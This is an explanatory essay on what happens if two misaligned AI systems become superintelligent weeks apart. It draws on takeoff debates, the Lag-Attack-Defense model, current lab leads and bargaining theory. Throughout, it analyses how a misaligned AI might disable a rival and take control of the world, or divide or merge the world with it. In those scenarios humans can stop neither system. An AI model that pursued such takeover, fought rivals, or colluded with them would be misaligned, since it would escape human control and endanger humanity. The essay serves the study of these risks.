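# Two superintelligences at nearly the same time: division, merger or war, and what each means for humans

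## The question and the ideas it rests on

In a near-simultaneous takeoff, two or more AI systems become superintelligent so close together that the first cannot take over the world before the second can resist. In the simplest version, one company's system A becomes superintelligent on 1 March and another company's system B does so on 22 March. Neither pursues goals that its makers, or people in general, would endorse, and their goals also conflict with each other. For three weeks A is the most capable agent on Earth. After that it has a rival, and humans cannot switch either of them off.

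The two AIs, A and B, might divide the world, merge into a single agent, or go to war. Which they do is largely a bargaining problem, of the kind economists and political scientists study when two parties can either share something or fight over it. The choice matters for humans because each outcome leaves a different amount of the world intact, and perhaps a different reason for anyone to keep people alive.

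### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research. A system that could plan military campaigns better than a general staff and research drugs better than a pharmaceutical company would qualify. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it excels at only one task.

An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers and humanity would not endorse. Suppose that training on mathematics left A valuing only finished proofs, so that it would cover farmland with computers to produce more of them, and that B was developed from a customer-service product and values high satisfaction ratings, even if there is no customer to give them. Either AI could harm people without being hostile to them.

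*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. System A's was fast, since it matched a good human engineer at New Year and was superintelligent two months later. The *lead* is the time between the first and second systems reaching a given level of ability. System A's lead over System B is three weeks.

Leads between real AI systems are already short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for language models, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and The Decoder put the median stay there at about seven weeks. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A seven-week lead may mean a modest difference in quality between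 today's models, but it could mean an enormous one near the top of a steep takeoff.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority in technology and resources to take complete control of the world. How much is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, A might have such an advantage over humans on 2 March but not over B on 23 March.

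A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) counts both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic as singletons.

In economics, a *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, so we can describe an agent as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. If A gets one point per proof, it prefers a 60 percent chance of 1,000 proofs, worth 600 points in expectation, to a guaranteed 500. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. If A and B are dividing 100 power stations and each always wants more power, a 50-50 split is Pareto optimal, and so is 90-10, but a settlement that leaves ten stations in ruins is not. A Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair, and the definition covers only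 the parties to the deal, so a settlement between A and B could be Pareto optimal even if no people were left on the planet.

### The argument over a single winner

Most of the early argument was about whether a second superintelligence would matter. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts, most from late 2008, between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. They disagreed about whether one such system could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

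Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback. Ordinary inventions help people invent other things but leave the inventor's brain as it was, whereas an AI that can redesign itself improves its own ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky imagined several states racing to run human minds on very fast computers, with one state a day ahead. Its digital researchers start at ten thousand times human speed, so they do about a year of work in the first hour, which they use to reach a hundred thousand times human speed. In the next hour they do about ten years of work and reach a million times human speed. At that rate, the remaining 22 hours of the lead give them roughly 2,500 years of research. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, but used it to show that a race becomes less stable when the technology being pursued speeds up the competitors' own research.

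Yudkowsky also thought that an AI in the lead would use its advantage. If it valued sharing technology and trading at 10 units and taking the universe at 1,000, it would take the universe unless something bound it not to.

Hanson thought the speed wildly implausible, estimating that a project that went from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would need its capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming this. He said it might take years to reach the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of growth to reach nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. Hanson's deeper objection was that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, and that information leaks. Leaks and shared standards keep the best competitor close to the second best, whereas the gap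 is wider when a technology depends on a few crucial design choices. So they partly disagreed about whether intelligence consists of a few deep ideas or a great many details.

Yudkowsky suggested, almost in passing, that several misaligned AIs might develop in step, trade improvements with one another, and "come to their own compromise, do a synchronized takeoff, and eat the biosphere". Yudkowsky gave this as a reason why a tie would not save anybody. The debate moved on without covering what the compromise would look like or whether the AIs could reach one.

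Six years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that a fast takeoff would probably leave one project in control. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group and included a dissent by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between a leading project and its nearest follower. For six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the gaps ran from one month (the first human in space) to 60 months. A takeoff that lasts days is shorter than nearly any such gap, so the first project would finish its takeoff before the second had begun. Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs of hours, days or at most weeks. A's two months would count as moderate, and Bostrom thought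 two projects could easily either overlap or not in a moderate takeoff.

Even if the two takeoffs overlap, the follower may still be far behind when the leader finishes. Bostrom imagined a takeoff of twelve months and a lead of six. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where its own work on itself outweighs everybody else's, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, the follower is six months into its takeoff, three months short of crossover, and still depends on its human engineers.

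The conclusion depends on the length of the lead. If the lead in the same example is three weeks instead of six months, then when the leader finishes, the follower has been past the crossover point for more than two months and has three weeks to go. Bostrom's comparison of durations is not enough to determine whether the leader can still win in those three weeks, because that depends on how long a decisive attack takes and how early a defender can blunt one.

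Christiano objected to the starting point, arguing that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, because they are more profitable at a larger scale. A small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which Christiano found conceivable but unlikely. Christiano agreed that if capabilities did leap that fast and took the world by surprise, the leader could end up with a decisive strategic advantage.

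One of Bostrom's premises has weakened since then. His historical gaps came from bombs and rockets, which need mines and factories, and the leading AI developers are now much closer together than that. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently and simultaneously refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems must be (Natalia Samoilova, *OpenAI and Anthropic Models Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, in the Russian science magazine N + 1, 2026, title translated). This is evidence that two developers can reach the same point at the same time. It is much weaker evidence that they would stay level through a takeoff, since small gaps can widen once the systems do most of their own research. Still, it is no longer far-fetched to assume a gap of weeks.

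### Partition, merger and war

If A cannot win outright, the two AIs could agree to a *partition*, in which each keeps its own goals and controls its own share of resources. A might take one hemisphere and half the solar system, and B the rest.

In a *merger*, the AIs hand their resources to one joint agent that serves a compromise between their goals. Wei Dai, an early writer on cooperation between AIs, argued that two AIs could do this by building a common successor. *Paths to singleton* (Hoffman 2016) describes a version that looks more like a negotiated surrender. If the weaker AI holds 30 percent of the pair's resources, the stronger one rewrites itself to spend some share between zero and 30 percent on the weaker one's goals, and both avoid the losses a conquest would cause.

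In a *war*, each side tries to destroy or capture what the other has. One side may win, both may be crippled, or the fighting may continue.

For Bostrom, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including how territory is allocated. It can contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does, and even a moral code could count if it enforced itself well enough. The common description of these endings as what happens "short of a singleton" is therefore not quite right.

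A merged AI plainly meets this definition. A treaty is harder to classify. If A and B keep separate arsenals and respect the border because the losses from crossing it would be too great, no agency stands above them and there is no singleton. Bostrom withholds the label even from a world government if independent space colonies lie within reach. But suppose A and B jointly build an enforcer that is stronger than either of them and holds both to the border. The enforcer then controls the allocation of territory and can put down any challenge, although A still wants its proofs and B its ratings. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Paths to singleton*, wanted to count such arrangements as "cooperative singletons", and Hoffman conceded that the line is a bit blurry. Strictly, then, only a partition with no common enforcer and a war that nobody has yet won fall short of a singleton.

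This affects how far a near-tie contradicts Bostrom. In his 2005 essay, he considered it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. In his 2014 book, he added that a world that began with several superintelligences might become a singleton almost immediately, by treaty. On that view, a tie between A and B could still end with a single power in charge, but one acting on two sets of goals.

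### Assumptions

All of this treats A and B as rather idealised agents. Hoffman listed the usual premises: advanced AIs will behave as though they have utility functions, those functions can be almost anything, and the AIs will seek resources and try to remove threats whatever their functions are. Each premise is open to doubt. A real system might have inconsistent goals, or stop once it had enough of what it wanted, and an AI that is easy to satisfy has much less to fight about. The bargaining arguments do need an AI's choices to be consistent enough for another AI to predict, but nothing here requires an AI to have a utility function written down inside it.

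They also need A to be one party. An AI system may run as millions of copies, and Grace noted that a very capable AI could lack any strategic advantage if different people controlled different instances. The analysis assumes that A's copies act together and B's do too.

A and B may also have conflicting goals. If they valued exactly the same outcomes, they would have little to bargain about, and Hoffman treats agents with the same utility function as effectively a single agent. Similar training might push two systems toward valuing the same outcomes. It might equally give each the goal of holding the most resources itself, in which case they would conflict because their goals are similar.

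The assumption that humans can stop neither system may be the most open to dispute. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might take two years, Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done. A two-month takeoff leaves far less time to notice and act, and with two systems in two companies, people would have to stop both. But a second system also gives people another chance to notice what is happening, and either AI might tell them about the other.

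## When a lead of weeks is enough to win alone

If System A becomes superintelligent three weeks before System B, whether that lead is enough depends on how long A needs to disable a rival and how long B needs to protect itself. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, turns this into a short calculation called the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

### Attack time, defence time and lead

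The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time (TT) runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An AI could pass that point before it is superintelligent, so this takeoff may end a little earlier than Bostrom's. Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs to prepare and launch an attack after its takeoff. Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs to put up a defence after its own takeoff. Lag time (LT) is the lead, from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's.

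An attack permanently disables any rival that has not finished its defence and has no effect on one that has. A single software flaw works roughly this way, since the target has either patched it or not.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT. The follower starts LT later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins alone if its attack comes first:

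TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time cancels from both sides, which leaves AT < LT + DT. The lead therefore has to be longer than attack time minus defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 8 and each takeoff takes 60. The critical lead is then 12 days. The leader can strike on day 80. If it has a 15-day lead, the follower finishes its takeoff on day 75 and needs until day 83 to protect itself, so the attack succeeds with three days to spare. If the lead is only 10 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 78 and both AIs survive. If defence took 25 days, a lead of one hour would be enough.

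If A leads by 21 days and B still needs 8 days to set up its defence, A beats B with any attack that takes less than 29 days. A 20-day attack would land on 21 March, the day before B becomes superintelligent, when B is still unfinished and protected by its company's ordinary security. So a three-week gap is a near-tie only if attacks are slow or defences are very quick.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that an attack would be quick, based on research into cyberwarfare. If B's software has 100 unknown flaws and each side has time to find one, B will patch the flaw it finds, but 99 times out of 100 A will have found a different one. Defenders gain the advantage only when they can find nearly all the flaws, so the research suggests that the advantage shifts from attackers to defenders as both sides invest more. Two superintelligences fighting for survival would invest a lot,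 so this evidence arguably favours B once B is running. An attack that had to destroy data centres and power plants might also take longer than one on software alone.

### What the model gives under uncertainty

Nobody knows any of these times, but it may be possible to guess which is longest. The leader always wins if the lead is longer than attack time, because it strikes before the follower's takeoff ends. It also wins if defence takes longer than attack. The leader therefore wins in four of the six possible orderings. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein filled in the probabilities for someone who expects a lead of months and attacks and defences that take days, with defence about twice as fast as attack.

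| Order, longest first | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, attack, defence | One winner | 0.70 |
| Lead, defence, attack | One winner | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lead | One winner | 0.01 |
| Defence, lead, attack | One winner | 0.01 |
| Attack, lead, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lead | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader can also win in the last two rows. With the 15-day lead above, for example, attack time is the longest of the three at 20 days, but the leader still wins because lead and defence time add up to 23 days.

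The 0.92 illustrates the method and is not a forecast. Nearly all of it comes from assuming that the lead lasts months and an attack lasts days. Someone who expects a lead of two or three weeks and an attack of about a month would move most of the probability into the last two rows, where the ordering alone does not determine the outcome.

For those cases, it helps to treat each time as uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, the lead averages 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. With the same standard deviations, the 20-day attack and 8-day defence give a 32 percent chance if the lead averages 10 days and 75 percent if it averages 15, so a few days matter a great deal near the critical lead.

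### Whether the leader would attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a second version of the model, it attacks only if that has the higher expected utility. Write p for its estimated chance of success, V for the value of victory, F for the value of a failed attack and N for the value of leaving the rival alone. It attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

If A values victory at 100, leaving B alone at 50 and a failed attempt at 0, trying to win is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If failure is nearly as good as never having tried, say 45, a chance of just over 9 percent is enough. If failure is a disaster valued at −1,000, A needs a chance of more than 95 percent, so a leader that put its chance at 92 percent would hold back.

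So the outcome depends heavily on what happens after a failed attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two penalties, retaliation and the loss of trade with the rival. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless the penalty is substantial, and that followers will almost always defend, because losing everything is much worse than wasting some effort on defence. Retaliation by a superintelligence with its own factories and weapons could well be a substantial penalty, although B may have neither in its first weeks. A also has less reason to leave B alone if it expects B to overtake it and strike later.

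The follower could attack too, but it would start later, so its attack works only if the lead plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. In the example with a 15-day lead and a 20-day attack, the leader would have to take more than 35 days to defend itself for this to work.

All this assumes that each AI knows which of them is ahead. Suppose A knows the gap is 15 days but thinks B is equally likely to have the lead. A's attack succeeds if A is ahead, but if A is behind, B's 8-day defence will be up long before A can strike. A's chance of success therefore falls from certainty to one half, and there is now a real risk that B is about to attack while A has no defence. Both changes make defence look better to A, and B can reason the same way.

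Having more rivals also makes it harder for A to win alone. A must beat each rival before that rival finishes its defence, and dividing its effort makes each attack slower. If A had an 80 percent chance against each of three rivals, and the chances were independent, it would beat all three only 51 percent of the time. The chances would probably not be fully independent, since several systems might share a flaw. But each rival could also attack A, which gives A more reason to maintain its own defences. With more competitors, the gaps between them also tend to be smaller, so A's lead is likely to be shorter.

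Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see most of this as good news, because they think people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Their model doesn't include bargaining, so A can only attack, defend or work on something else.

### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

Since takeoff time drops out of the inequality, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it doesn't affect whether there is a single winner. A 15-day lead gives the same result whether both takeoffs last 60 days or 600. They present this as a disagreement with Bostrom, who thought that a takeoff that starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between competitors.

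The cancellation is correct as algebra, but it requires both takeoffs to be equally long. If they differ, the lead at the end decides the outcome. With the 10-day lead that was too short above, if A's takeoff lasts 60 days and B's takes 10 percent longer, B finishes 16 days behind and A wins. If B's takes 10 percent less time, B finishes only 4 days behind. If A's takeoff lasts 600 days instead, the same 10 percent difference puts B either 70 days behind or 50 days ahead. Over a long takeoff, small differences in speed can outweigh the starting lead. The paper allows for this and gives the example of an aligned system slowed by its extra constraints.

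How long attack and defence take depends on how capable the two AIs are relative to each other, and the same lead produces a larger capability gap in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose that ability, measured for example as the amount of research a system can do in a day, doubles every *d* weeks. Then a lead of *L* weeks makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Doubling time | 3-week lead | 7-week lead | 17-week lead |
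|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 13 weeks | 1.17 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 weeks | 1.7 | 3.4 | 19 |
| 1 week | 8 | 128 | 131,072 |

If ability doubles every six months, A's three-week lead makes it 8 percent more capable than B. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes A eight times as capable. A's attack would probably take less time in the second case, and B's defence would probably hold less well.

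Economists who study conflict often use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into a chance of winning. In the simplest one, a side that is *r* times as strong wins with probability *r*/(1 + *r*). An 8 percent edge gives A a 52 percent chance, and being eight times as strong gives it an 89 percent chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that they can't claim the course of the takeoff makes no difference once their model uses chances of winning instead of certain success or failure. So takeoff time cancels only in the simplest version of their model.

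The doubling in the formula cannot continue forever. If A reached a hardware or physical limit in mid-March, B would close most of the gap by the end of the month. An attack may also include steps that more intelligence does not speed up much, such as making or moving equipment.

### Why a slow takeoff can also produce a winner

In the formula, the lead matters only relative to the doubling time. A lead of 18 months with a six-month doubling time gives a factor of eight, as does a lead of three weeks with a one-week doubling time. A slow takeoff can therefore still produce a single winner if one side can stay far enough ahead.

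Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that somebody might still win alone if, as Christiano expects, the future is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. To estimate the lead required, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo suggested that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead would have been enough then, the equivalent at 10 to 100 times the speed is between 3 years and about 16 weeks.

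Kokotajlo answered Christiano's objection about small groups by arguing that the leader does not have to outpace everybody else combined if it can use their published work while keeping its own secret. Suppose every project can draw on 1,000 public discoveries, and the leader makes 12 secret ones a month while the runner-up makes 10. After ten months, the leader has 1,120 and the runner-up has 1,100, even if all the other projects together have made far more than the leader's 120. The gap grows every month, and it grows faster if each discovery speeds up research.

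This depends on keeping secrets for months or years. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research would, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Other projects could pool their work against the leader, but he expected such coalitions to be harder to run than a trade embargo, and noted that a successful one would in effect be another project that could win. He put the chance that one project could take over in such a future at 30 percent or more. He acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy, and his claims about past wars are guesses about battles that never took place.

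The analogy gives less support to the idea that a lead of weeks is enough. At 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, three weeks correspond to less than six years of that era's progress. For three weeks to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be about 520 times as fast. On Kokotajlo's numbers, then, a three-week lead wins outright only in a takeoff several times faster than the fastest one the essay considers, whereas a four-month lead might be enough within that range.

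### How long leads are now

Real leads mostly range from a few weeks to a year, depending on who is being compared. Among the top American companies, they are short. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2.

Epoch put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, counting an open model as having caught up once it is not significantly worse. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap is six months. Epoch also warned that both figures may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private.

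Sources disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier was American. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reported that, according to the index, the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and the top American model was ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The difference had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

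Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure the lead in test scores or in time. If the best models all score close together on a test, a follower can be within 3 percent of the leader and still need months to catch up. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the first day of results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. On an outside index, it came third, behind those two.

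These measurements are too coarse for a race that could be decided by a few days. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 155.8 to 167.5, which includes the scores of both its main rivals. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) calculated from a chart of Anthropic's models on a related index that 1.6 or 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. A's lead over B would therefore be a fraction of the error on a single score. Some of the error is shared between models, so comparisons are a bit more reliable than this suggests, but probably not to within three weeks.

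### Why public scores can mislead

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Epoch noted that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company that seems seven weeks behind may have a better model running internally, and so may the company in front. The system that matters in a takeoff is the best one doing research inside each company, whether or not it has been released.

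Companies have good reason to keep their progress secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. When OpenAI published internal figures in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

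Those figures were for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data.

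Loss is a poor guide to who is ahead because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. General capability indices show no break like the one in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. If ability were improving seven times as fast, today's leads would matter far more than they did in 2025. The break may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once.

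METR's estimate for Anthropic is more modest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In the doubling formula, doubling the speed halves *d*, which squares the leader's advantage. A three-week lead then gives an advantage of 1.17 times instead of 1.08, and a seven-week lead gives about 1.45 instead of 1.2.

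Such an acceleration need not happen everywhere at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, argued in late 2026 that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. OpenAI pulled ahead after its speed-up, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead after its own. If that is right, two companies can follow similar paths and still swap places because one gets the same boost a year later. Two takeoffs could separate in the same way, which is another reason to doubt that today's gaps will carry over unchanged.

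### Delays as long as the lead

A company can also give up time on purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. That is at least twice A's lead over B. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

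The company did not necessarily lose six weeks, though. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. Other research also continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thought this estimate was slightly too low.

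Lifland expected more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's median estimate was that keeping this up throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If a company with a 15-day lead waited and its rival did not, it could lose nearly all of that lead, which in the earlier example would mean two survivors instead of a single winner. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If it applied to every company, the gaps between them might stay much as they are.

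## Why rational rivals should prefer a deal to a war

Suppose A's lead is too short. By April both AIs have working defences, neither can disable the other with one attack, and a war between them would be long and destructive. But they could negotiate, an option the Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out. Political scientists have a theory of why two rational parties in that position should prefer a deal to a war.

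### The puzzle of war

Wars destroy things, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that most explanations of war don't address this. One popular explanation is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting. Fearon accepted that, but pointed out that it doesn't explain why states would choose something so destructive to both sides. Another explanation is that each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses. But a war can be better than the present situation and still worse than a deal, so a proper explanation has to show what prevents the deal.

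Fearon set aside wars that start because leaders are irrational, or because leaders get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. These causes probably explain many human wars. They apply less to A and B, because a superintelligence should make fewer simple mistakes and would be risking its own data centres.

### The bargaining range

Suppose the winner of a war takes the whole prize, which is worth 1. A wins with probability *p*. Fighting causes A losses of *a* and B losses of *b*, measured on the same scale as the prize. A's expected result from a war is then *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*.

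A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that A's share must be below *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer a deal to a war if A's share, *x*, satisfies

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

This is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything at all.

Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose A the equivalent of 10 percent of what is at stake and B 15 percent. A can then expect 50 percent from a war and B can expect 25 percent. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 75 percent is better for both of them. The model does not determine where in that 25-point range they settle.

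The range of acceptable deals does not depend on what each side holds at the start. Suppose A used its three weeks alone to take 90 percent of the world's computing power. B would rather fight than live with 10 percent, because a war is worth 25 percent to it. But A would rather give up 15 points than fight, so B should get a larger share without a war. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), prove that at most one side can prefer war to the existing division. In this example, the two war values add up to only 75 percent, so any division of the whole gives at least one side more than it would expect from fighting.

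Slantchev also shows that a side that is certain to lose a war may still get something from a deal. If A is sure to win but would suffer losses worth a tenth of the prize, A gains by accepting any share above 90 percent. B can therefore ask for up to a tenth of the prize in return for not fighting.

### What a war would cost a superintelligence

Most obviously, a war would destroy resources such as power stations, chip factories and the data centres that A and B run on. While factories make weapons, they can't make anything else. A war could also ruin both sides, or leave the winner too weak to resist a third system, C, that finishes its takeoff in the summer. If there is a 5 percent chance of either outcome, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is at least five percentage points wide.

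Delay matters too, especially to an AI that wants to settle other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, a probe that leaves today at the speed of light can reach only places that are now within about 16.6 billion light years, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). A year's delay brings that boundary about one light year closer. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion.

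That is a lot in absolute terms. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, so a year's delay would put roughly 360 billion of them out of reach, about as many as a large galaxy contains. But in Fearon's model, the losses from war are relative to the prize. If A and B are fighting over everything they could ever reach, a year-long war that wrecks the Earth wastes almost none of it.

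The range is then extremely narrow. If a war wastes 1 percent of the prize and A has a 60 percent chance of winning, A would accept anything above 59.4 percent of the prize and B would concede up to 60.4 percent. If A puts its chance at 62 percent while B still puts it at 60, A will demand at least 61.4 percent. That is more than B will concede, so no deal exists that both prefer to fighting. In the earlier example, the same disagreement would have used up less than a tenth of the range. If the only loss from war were a year's delay, the two estimates would have to agree to within about two parts in ten billion for a deal to be possible.

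This argument about cosmic prizes is an inference from Fearon's formula. Fearon was writing about states, whose losses in war can easily equal a sizeable part of what they are fighting over. A narrow range of acceptable deals also does not cause war on its own, because two AIs that both know the true odds can still find a deal within it. Fearon argued that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the danger comes from information that only one of them has. The range may not be narrow, either. A 5 percent risk of mutual ruin is a vastly larger expected loss than a year's delay, and an AI that cares mainly about proofs finished this decade would lose much of what it wants in a long war on Earth.

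Keeping the peace can also take a lot of resources, which Slantchev's model of the bargaining range leaves out. Two AIs that do not trust each other would have to keep up their defences, perhaps forever. If defence uses up 0.13 for each of them in the earlier example, A needs a share of at least 63 percent to do better than war, but B will concede at most 62 percent. Fighting once to remove the threat is then better for at least one side than any armed peace. A deal to disarm would save both sides these resources, but only if each could trust the other to keep it.

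Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, reached the related conclusion that war becomes more likely the more the future matters. Peace means sharing what there is today and also giving up the chance to gain a permanent advantage by winning. The finding is worrying because two AIs may plan billions of years ahead, although such AIs would also gain the most from a treaty that held.

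### Attitudes to risk

So far, A and B have been neutral about risk. Each values half the prize as much as a 50 percent chance of all of it. This would be true of A if it could always turn twice the resources into twice as many proofs.

If two evenly matched AIs each value a share of the prize by its square root, a quarter is worth 0.5 to them and the whole prize is worth 1. A 50 percent chance of winning everything is also worth 0.5, so each would settle for a quarter. Both would prefer any split between 25–75 and 75–25 to fighting, even if the war destroyed nothing. For cautious AIs, the fear of losing everything could therefore create a much wider range of acceptable deals than the damage from war does.

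Now suppose that both AIs value a share by its square. The even fight is still worth 0.5 to each, but each now needs about 71 percent of the prize to be equally satisfied, since 0.71 squared is about 0.5. Together they need about 141 percent, so no split can satisfy both. Only a lottery can, such as a fair coin toss for the whole prize, which gives each AI the same chance of winning as the war would, without the damage. However, if a war would destroy more than about 29 percent of the prize, both AIs would prefer an equal split to fighting.

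If A is the cautious kind and B is the gambling kind, A will accept anything above 25 percent and B will insist on at least 71 percent. They can still make a deal, but A gets only 25 to 29 percent, even though the two are equally strong.

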